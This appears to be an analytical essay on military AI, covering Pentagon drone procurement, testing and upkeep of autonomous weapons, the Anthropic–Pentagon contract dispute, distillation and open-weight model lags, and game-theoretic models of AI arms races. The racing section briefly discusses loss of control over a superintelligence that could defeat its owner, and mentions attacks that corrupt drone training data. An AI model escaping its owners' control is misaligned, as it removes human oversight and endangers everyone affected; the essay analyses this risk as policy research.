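The Massed Modular Aircraft is the Air Force's response to losing 45 Reaper drones over Iran. Replacing them with new Reapers, at $30 million to $50 million each, would cost at least $1.35 billion. The same number of the new aircraft would cost $450 million at the planned price. In December 2026 the Pentagon picked seven companies to build prototypes, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, DIU usher MMA competition along with 7 new awards* (2026).

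The aircraft already has a demanding specification. It has to carry 2,800 pounds over long distances, swap sensors, and fire several types of missile, including the JASSM. The Air Force also wants 100 in service by 2029, about a year after the prototypes first fly. It will probably have to drop some requirements, accept a later date or pay more than planned.

### The request for $50 billion

On 14 October 2026 Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion to expand production of autonomous systems, and spoke of buying one-way attack drones by the million in future years. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the $50 billion as a one-time investment, separate from the $53.6 billion for drones and related work in the 2027 budget request. Less than a third of the budget request's drone funding would buy drones and other uncrewed systems. Most of the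 rest is for defences against drones and for supplying forces under attack.

Hegseth wanted the $50 billion to come through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The administration was seeking $350 billion for defence this way. House Republicans offered $60 billion in July, and the Senate did not vote on a plan before the November elections, according to Mesa's *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (2026). By 19 November Senate Republicans had given up hope of passing the larger package, as the title of Santaliz's *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (2026) indicates. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said it was "not going to happen".

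Senate appropriators have proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget, with drones among their priorities, though other military programmes could lose funding. Emil Michael had said in June that if reconciliation failed, the Pentagon would consider how many exquisite weapons it was "willing to sacrifice" for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Such cuts would be better evidence of changed priorities than a request for extra money.

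### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as the main example, and considers which of them a major war would remove:

| Barrier | Example | What a major war would change |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The Navy keeps only a tiny share of its warships' data, which limits training | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
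| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Commanders would resist at first, then adapt |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices shared the Switchblade | Reviews would speed up |
| Politics | Congress kept the Global Hawk | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | Makers of uncrewed ships compete with AI data centres for engines | Output would grow, but shortages of batteries, rare earths and basic chips would last |
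| Testing | The Navy took six years after its first flight to clear the Fire Scout drone helicopter for use | Faster, with some minimum standard |
| Integration | A warship captain fighting the Houthis put off an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat | Still complex, however urgent the need |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan could wait up to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps would speed up, but people would still approve the use of force |

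In Iraq in 2006, pairing Apache helicopters with drones raised the success rate of missions from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent, according to the commander. From 2014 the U.S. Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow drone. Infantry units had found the Shadow useful as a scout, but it took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army still continued the pairing until 2025, and named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion partly for persisting with it.

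Steckler relies mainly on interviews and personal experience, and does not estimate how much delay each barrier causes. The LUCAS project overcame most of these barriers in peacetime, so they are evidently weaker for a small project with a clear purpose.

### Does constraint produce lethality?

Ruzic compares three ways of buying military AI. Western states put oversight, technical quality and low risk first, and accept long delays. Russia accepts less reliable weapons, sends them to the front early and improves them using operators' reports. China, in Ruzic's account, combines advanced technology with fast adoption because the state sets common technical standards and moves commercial AI into military use through permanent channels. Ruzic treats Ukraine separately because its methods depend on a fight for survival.

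Ruzic concludes from this comparison that constraint makes a military more lethal by forcing it to value speed and low cost. The main Russian example, the Lancet, was chosen because it succeeded, and its hit rate is Russia's own claim. Kronshtadt worked under the same sanctions and produced the Orion, which Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot down. A fair test would also count failures, in both constrained and unconstrained countries.

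Ruzic accepts that scarcity can also do harm, and says that constraints are useful only if they push a military towards speed and low cost. It is hard to tell in advance which constraints will do this. Unless researchers can predict which sanctions will help a weapons programme, they can treat any success as support for the theory and attribute any failure to the wrong kind of constraint.

China is also an awkward case, because Ruzic describes it as rich in money, chips and factories. Ruzic answers that a rich state can choose the methods that scarcity forces on a poor one. This claim is weaker than the title *Constraint Breeds Lethality* implies, but more believable. LUCAS supports it, as does a figure Ruzic quotes from a British minister, that Britain's drone deliveries to Ukraine rose from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025. The article also says that its Chinese model is deduced from public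 signs, because outsiders cannot see how Chinese procurement works.

Ruzic wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by cost per effect. In the article's example, a $30 million Reaper that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, ten times as much as a $30,000 loitering munition that destroys one. But this comparison assumes that every munition hits. At a hit rate of 30 percent, the munition costs $100,000 per target, and at 10 percent it costs $300,000, the same as the Reaper. The example also leaves out the cost of the Reaper's missiles and crew, and the value of its surveillance.

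Another recommendation is to make fast procurement permanent, with Replicator as a model. Replicator's timetable was fast, but its deliveries were not.

### Testing cheap weapons

Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, but now sometimes takes two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This is a reasonable way to test a cheap drone with a human pilot. If the drone fails, the unit loses a few hundred dollars but learns how it behaves under real jamming, which a test range might not reproduce.

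Systems that share software can all fail at once. Suppose an army stores 10,000 drones. If each has a 5 percent chance of a broken motor, about 500 will fail, and the army can plan for that by launching a few extra. If instead there is a 5 percent chance that all of them carry the same software fault, the average number of failures is still 500, but the army will lose either none of the drones or all 10,000, perhaps on the first day of a war.

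A fault can stay hidden if it appears only in certain conditions. A thousand flights in summer would not reveal that the software identifies snow-covered tractors as tanks. The enemy will also look for such faults. Steckler wants the Pentagon to hire teams to attack its systems before the enemy does, by corrupting their training data and fooling their sensors.

Buying from several firms limits the damage, provided that their drones do not all run the same model. Drone Dominance buys from 11 suppliers. But each additional type of drone needs its own spare parts and training.

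When software chooses targets, a mistake can kill the wrong people, so testers need to show that such mistakes are rare before the system is used. To be 95 percent confident that a system picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts, they need about 3,000 realistic trials without an error. In the second Gauntlet, operators flew 1,858 flights with 23 types of drone, or about 81 flights each. Even 81 perfect flights would show only that a drone's error rate is probably below about one in 27. If a force used 200,000 drones, an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 200 wrong strikes.

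Testing can also take too long. The Fire Scout first flew in 2013, a year after the Navy signed the contract, and entered service in 2019. Five years later the Navy decided to get rid of it. But rushing has also caused delays. THAAD began testing in 1995 and failed repeatedly, which its manufacturer later blamed on hurried development and poor quality control. It did not enter service until 2008.

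How much a weapon should be tested therefore depends less on its price than on what it can decide and how many copies share its software. But in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its central testing office, which serves the whole force, by nearly 74 percent. Two former directors of the office warned that troops could receive "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

### Updates, spare parts and retraining

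Software needs upkeep even when the drone is disposable. When the enemy changes its camouflage or jamming, engineers have to collect new images, retrain the model, test it and install it on every drone. If an update takes ten minutes per drone, updating 200,000 drones takes over 33,000 hours, a year's work for about 17 people. Monthly updates would take about 200 people. A dock that updated many drones at once would save most of this labour, but the army would have to plan for it before stockpiling the drones.

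Retraining can also make a model worse at something it used to do well. Steckler describes research on driverless cars in which training on crash data made the cars swerve so hard that they crashed more often. Engineers therefore have to repeat old tests after each update and keep the previous version in case they need it.

The data for these systems is often poor. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said that the service's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. Ukraine's ministry, by contrast, already gives the country's companies millions of labelled battlefield images.

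Uncrewed systems have ordinary mechanical problems. Catapults that launch medium-sized drones in Ukraine break after about 20 launches. On a crewed ship, sailors can clear a seagull out of an air intake, but designers of uncrewed ships are still working out who would do it. Such breakdowns matter much more for a $10 million aircraft that has to fly for years than for a drone that flies once.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

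A military can also lose a supplier. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven, and Google let its contract lapse. The dispute with Anthropic in 2026 affected a tool the military was already using in operations.

In his January strategy, Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without a person involved, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He was also concerned that AI could combine data the government can legally buy into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law did not yet account for this. The company said it accepted that the military makes military decisions.

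Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use. They said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that the department had its own rules on autonomous weapons. They objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out, since it might refuse permission in the middle of one. When Anthropic held to its terms, Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

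The evidence on testing supports Amodei's doubts about reliability. The Pentagon has a fair point that voters cannot remove a company's executives, but its assurance rests partly on rules it can rewrite. The main directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define what is appropriate, and the administration ordered the department to update it by September 2026. Anthropic's limits could not bind the military for long either, because OpenAI and Google signed contracts without the same guardrails, which led to some resignations.

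Whichever side was right, the Pentagon had made itself hard to supply. The Pentagon took about seven months to move 90 percent of its classified work to other models. A force that wants new models within 30 days of release has to be able to swap them anyway, which requires standard connections between the model and the force's other software, the force's own set of test questions, and a second model that its staff already know how to use. Each swap still requires new testing, because two models with similar average scores can fail on different questions.

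An open-weight model gives more protection, since nobody can withdraw a copy already on the military's own computers. The military can also retrain it on secret data and run it without a network link, as EdgeRunner AI's model shows. But the military has to find and pay engineers to keep it up to date. An enemy can also download the same original model and search it for weaknesses, and retraining may not remove them all.

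Open-weight models are therefore most attractive for jobs they already do well, such as answering questions from manuals or recognising vehicles. The cheaper models stalled partway through long cyberattacks, so a military that relied on open-weight models alone for these would give up capability to gain independence from suppliers. It could keep a frontier model for that work and have an open-weight one installed and tested in case the supplier leaves.

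## How long a lead lasts and what that does to an arms race

A military that keeps an open-weight model in reserve will usually have one only a few months behind the best, and so will its enemies. The shorter that delay, the less a country gains by being first and the less reason it has to take risks to get there.

### Copying a model through its answers

The delay is short partly because of distillation. A developer sends a huge number of questions to a strong model, the teacher, then trains a weaker model, the student, to give similar answers. The student learns from finished examples, so its developer needs much less data and computing power than the teacher's developer did. An ordinary paid account gives access to the teacher's answers, so nobody has to steal its parameters.

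Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites a 2023 experiment in which Stanford researchers made a capable student model for $600. Training Llama, a model from Meta, had cost $82,000. This comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is. The researchers started from Llama and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model, so their $600 came on top of what Meta had already spent.

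Anthropic has accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to send millions of requests to Claude. Elbaum thinks distillation very probably explains much of China's recent progress, since Chinese labs lack the resources for all the trial and error needed to discover new capabilities. But other things have helped them too, and it would be hard to measure distillation's share.

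### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long each open-weight model came out after the first public closed model with an equal or higher score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind.

Government testers have found longer delays. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model was only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public.

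CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, roughly matched an American model from the previous December. On cyber tasks, AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models it tested in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

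| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The delay also grows by a day every day until the next open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release and 93 days behind by 3 December. If open-weight developers released a new model every four months and each was two months behind at release, the delay would range from two to six months and average four. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the delay at about four months.

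A model can be only slightly behind on average but much further behind on particular tasks. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind on general ability when it came out in July 2026. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at attacking computer systems. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. One possible reason is that a model trained this way can learn only from the answers another model gives, and AI companies try to block requests for working attacks.

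These delays are short by military standards. Even if AI made weapons research ten times as fast, a lead of eight months would equal only six years of ordinary progress, far less than the coalition's lead in the 1991 Gulf War.

A lead of a few months can still be valuable for defence. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get an open-weight model that can exploit them.

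### Falling prices

Old capabilities also get cheaper quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises research by the group Epoch AI, which found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

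The price of a new capability falls about 75-fold a year at first, but the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The first company to reach a level of performance can charge a premium only until competitors reach it too.

Anthropic spent about $100,000 finding the weakness in HAWK. If the cost of a similar discovery fell 13-fold a year, it would be about $7,700 after one year and $600 after two, well within a criminal gang's budget. Nobody has shown that codebreaking follows this trend, and Roodman and Bye warn that their tests are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Checking a model's work can also cost more than producing it, as it did with Claude's attack on AES. Investors may also be subsidizing some of the fall in prices, since AI companies have been selling at a loss.

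Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A drone's processor is weaker than that, but a vehicle or a company headquarters could carry one of these cards. A force that can wait a year may therefore get much of today's best performance on equipment it can take to the front.

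The best performance available doesn't get cheaper in the same way, because the newest models tend to be larger and to reason for longer. A country can spend less and less if it accepts last year's model, but not if it always wants the strongest one.

### Chip controls and unreleased models

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 to slow Chinese AI development. Elbaum says the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 15 percent. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Chinese chips has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

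Chinese companies could get around the restrictions by renting American chips in other countries. An American rule written to close this gap took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the aim is to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips.

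The rule may slow Moonshot's releases. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the company expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. How much it loses will depend on what officials count as "significant" and how well they can trace a data centre's customers.

Chip controls do not stop distillation, because a Chinese lab can still query an American model over the internet and train on its answers. But the copied model needs chips to run on, so the American lead in chips may outlast the lead in model quality. If both countries had equally good models and the United States had five times the computing power, it could run about five times as many copies. The number of copies matters to the argument that millions of automated researchers would produce superior weapons.

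Published scores also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached a given score earlier with private ones. If an American lab keeps a model private for six months and a rival matches it three months after release, the lab's lead was nine months, though public scores would show only three. Chinese labs may have private models too, so public comparisons can make the American lead look either too short or too long.

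Elbaum wants the Pentagon to use this period. An American executive order already sets up a voluntary scheme for giving the federal government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. Elbaum would place Pentagon staff inside the leading labs, delay the release of models with breakthrough capabilities, and pay the labs for lost sales. New models come out every four to six months, so the military would be starting on the next model by the time a rival had copied the last one.

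The plan works only if the military can install a model quickly. The military took seven months to move most of its classified work off Anthropic's models, so a 30-day head start is of little use to it.

### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to work out how much safety competitors will give up for speed. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

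Precautions slow a team down, so each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the winner has already deployed its AI.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much worse it is to lose than to win. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

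Consider a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own. If it cuts its safety by a tiny amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, because a rival with the same level of safety would succeed just as often. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs *x*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when:

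s = µ ÷ (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. With *µ* set at 1, it changes with the value of second place as follows:

| How bad it is to lose (e) | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as bad as a disaster) | 50% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

When second place is nearly as good as first, no team skimps on precautions, even with five teams competing. When losing is as bad as a disaster, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster, although each would be twice as well off if both took every precaution. They don't, because if both did, either could gain by being slightly less careful than the other.

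The result changes if everyone knows that the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by *d*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team has to choose a level below *s* − *d* to overtake. That is not worth doing if *s* is *d*/*e* or less, so the leader can set its safety as high as *d*/*e* and still win. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* at 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If *e* falls to 0.5, its safety level rises to 0.6.

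Easy copying therefore narrows the lead, which makes the race more dangerous, but it also makes second place more bearable, which makes the race safer. If copying halved both *d* and *e*, the leader's safety wouldn't change. A short lead makes a race safer only if governments believe they would lose little by coming second.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take the least risk when they know nothing about anyone's capability. With two teams, and with both *e* and *µ* set to 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if everyone knows everyone's capability. Published test scores and successful spying could therefore make a race more dangerous.

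The model is very simple. Teams choose their safety level only once, and precautions always slow them down. In practice, testing can help a military adopt a tool sooner, because soldiers will not use one they distrust. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster harms everyone equally. Still, governments do face the choice it describes. Hegseth was accepting a lower *s* to win when he wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment.

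### Whether racing defeats itself

The strongest reason to race is the belief that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes this belief is true and argues that racing would then be too dangerous to be worthwhile.

They say that superintelligence could give a decisive advantage only if it improved military power very suddenly and could also defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. If the improvement were slower, rivals would keep up or interfere before the leader had finished.

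If both conditions hold, the first danger is war. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project is complete, perhaps with a cyberattack or conventional missiles. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid that risk, and find a problem with each:

- The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing, and there is no need to race against it.
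- The leader might keep the project secret, but a project that needs enormous data centres is hard to hide.
- The rival might expect to win, but then the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Spying makes the problem worse. If the rival can steal the leader's work, the leader's research spending benefits both sides, but if the rival can't steal it, the rival has more reason to attack.

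Another danger is losing control of the AI. A sudden jump in capability leaves little time to develop new ways of controlling it, and an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's.

Even a fully obedient AI would threaten democracy. Whoever controlled it, perhaps one company or one government agency, would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over its rivals. That would make a coup much easier, so a country that raced to protect democracy from an authoritarian rival could lose its own democracy as a result.

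Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that puts the chance of its rival holding back at *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. It should hold back if *p* is more than one in nine, or about 11 percent. With a threshold this low, even inspections that are far from perfect could give a state enough confidence to hold back.

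The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone:

| Payoff for racing alone | Chance of the rival holding back that makes restraint worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 2 | more than 11% |
| 9 | more than 50% |
| 12 | no chance is high enough |

The last case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. People who favour racing in effect claim that winning alone is worth more than 10. Katzke and Futerman claim that war, loss of control or a coup would destroy most of the winnings.

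### The fear of losing

Supporters of racing reply that holding back means relying on the rival's good faith, which they consider too great a risk. If the rival cheats and succeeds, they argue, the country that kept its word may never get another chance to defend itself. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

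Katzke and Futerman show the force of this reply with an example. An American government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. The government will build, because it prefers a 10 percent risk to a 20 percent risk. To change its mind, an agreement would have to bring the risk from China below 10 percent.

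*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. Investors usually wait longer before making an irreversible decision if a mistake would cost more. In the paper's model, the fear of coming second cancels that effect, and players race however large the catastrophe would be. A country that holds back may still suffer the disaster its rival causes.

Others argue that racing makes the feared outcome more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that a country can't treat its opponents' behaviour as fixed, because racing gives them more reason to race too. In the 10-and-20-percent example, American racing might raise the chance of a Chinese project well above 20 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead states to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence.

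The evidence on delays favours the critics of racing so far. AI has improved quickly, but rivals have usually caught up within months, and a decisive advantage requires a sudden and lasting lead. The jump in cyber capability in April 2026 is a reason for caution, because it showed that progress can be uneven. Nobody has tested whether any AI could disable a nuclear arsenal. A government might race anyway, because its decision depends on how bad it believes losing would be.

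### What changes when the weapons are cheap

Coming second in a contest over cheap drones is usually bearable, so *e* is low in the racing model. Russia took the lead in fibre-optic drones, for example, but Ukraine soon caught up. A country therefore has little reason to field an untested drone in peacetime just to be first.

With drones, however, the risk depends on every country's precautions, not just the winner's, because every country can use its own. If 90 countries each had an independent 1 percent chance a year of causing a serious accident with autonomous drones, the chance of at least one accident would be about 60 percent a year (1 − 0.99⁹⁰). Each accident would be far smaller than the disaster in the racing model, but one at a tense border could start a war.

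A race to produce drones also has no set end point. If each of two rivals insists on having 10 percent more drones than the other, ten rounds of buying will make the fleets about 2.6 times as large (1.1¹⁰) without making either side safer. Russia and the United States already want very large numbers of attack drones, and they will have to pay to keep the software up to date even if they stop adding drones.

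Cheap drones may make governments quicker to use force, since a drone has no crew to lose. The United States would have found the loss of the Reapers over Iran much harder to accept politically if each had carried a pilot. But the absence of a crew can also make it easier for a government to hold back after a loss. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

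### The Kalashnikovs of tomorrow

In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They predicted that such weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, these would not need rare and expensive materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. The signatories expected the weapons to reach the black market and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords.

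The letter's claims about price and materials were right, as the drones in Ukraine show. A person still picks the target for most of those drones, so they fall short of what the letter described, but Russia's V2U comes close.

The letter's prediction about the black market has been less accurate so far. The Houthis, who are among the armed groups that have used long-range attack drones most, got much of their technology from Iran's government. But the parts are sold openly, and a group that wants to attack a crowd or a politician doesn't need thousands of drones.

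A Kalashnikov from the 1950s still works, but a drone's guidance software can become useless against an army that has changed its jamming or disguises. A group without engineers to update that software will struggle to fight a modern army. The old software may still work well enough against civilians, who have no jammers.

Diplomacy has moved slowly. Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, but decisions there need consensus, so one major power can block them. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to hold further talks in New York, with 166 states in favor, 15 abstaining and 3 opposed, including Russia.

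### What inspectors could check

Arms control is easier for some technologies than others. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask whether inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and how widely the technology is already used in ordinary life. Inspectors have to see more when the two uses look alike, and if the technology is everywhere, they will learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. A state may then prefer an arms race to being inspected.

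Regulators can use computing thresholds to decide which AI projects need supervision. The European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training on that scale requires large data centres, which satellites can see. Inspectors could also gather evidence from electricity use, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on the chips.

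The same threshold would miss a drone's vision model by a wide margin. Say such a model needs about 3 × 10¹¹ calculations to learn from one image, and its developer shows it Ukraine's 5 million labelled frames 100 times each:

5 × 10⁶ × 100 × 3 × 10¹¹ = 1.5 × 10²⁰

That is about 67,000 times below the threshold. A limit low enough to cover it would also cover software for farms, factories and cars. Gupta and Reddie point to this gap when they criticise controls based on computing power.

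| | Frontier training | Cheap weapons with small models |
|---|---|---|
| Visible signs | Huge data centres and power lines | Ordinary drones and workshops |
| Computing threshold | Covers most of it | Misses it |
| Chip controls | Slow it down | Have not kept commercial chips out of Russian drones |
| Countries involved | A few | More than 90 already operate drones |
| What a treaty could limit | The size or purpose of training runs | How forces use the weapons |

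Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about a treaty on superintelligence because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI. That seems less likely now than when they wrote in 2024. Private companies build the most capable models and sell them to the public, and Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. An inspector might be unable to tell whether a vast data centre was training a dangerous system or the next commercial product. Distillation also weakens computing thresholds, because a student model can fall below a limit that its teacher exceeded.

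Treaties on drones would be even harder to verify. A drone that needs a person to choose its target may look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn the first into the second. A state would also hesitate to show inspectors its guidance software, since anyone who understands how it recognises a tank can work out how to fool it. Katzke and Futerman suggest separate agreements for such weapons.

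Those agreements could limit conduct, for example by forbidding software to choose human targets. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which are also cheap and easy to hide, is a precedent. More than 160 countries joined it, and many destroyed their stocks. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and after Russia invaded Ukraine, five European countries near Russia decided to leave. Such a rule can restrain many governments in peacetime but is much weaker when they fear invasion.

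### American and Chinese statements on military AI

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their countries' more recent statements are broader but vaguer. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no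 written statement from the talks included this.

Even a written promise of this kind would leave open what counts as human involvement. A pilot who marks a vehicle and lets the drone finish the attack is involved in the decision, and so is an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day from a list sorted by software. People approved the strike on the school in Minab. To restrain either country, the agreement would have to define how much time and information a person needs before approving an attack, and neither government has published anything that specific.

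The incident channel requires less of both sides. If a Chinese drone attacked an American ship because its software had mistaken the ship for something else, Beijing could use the channel to say so before Washington decided how to respond.
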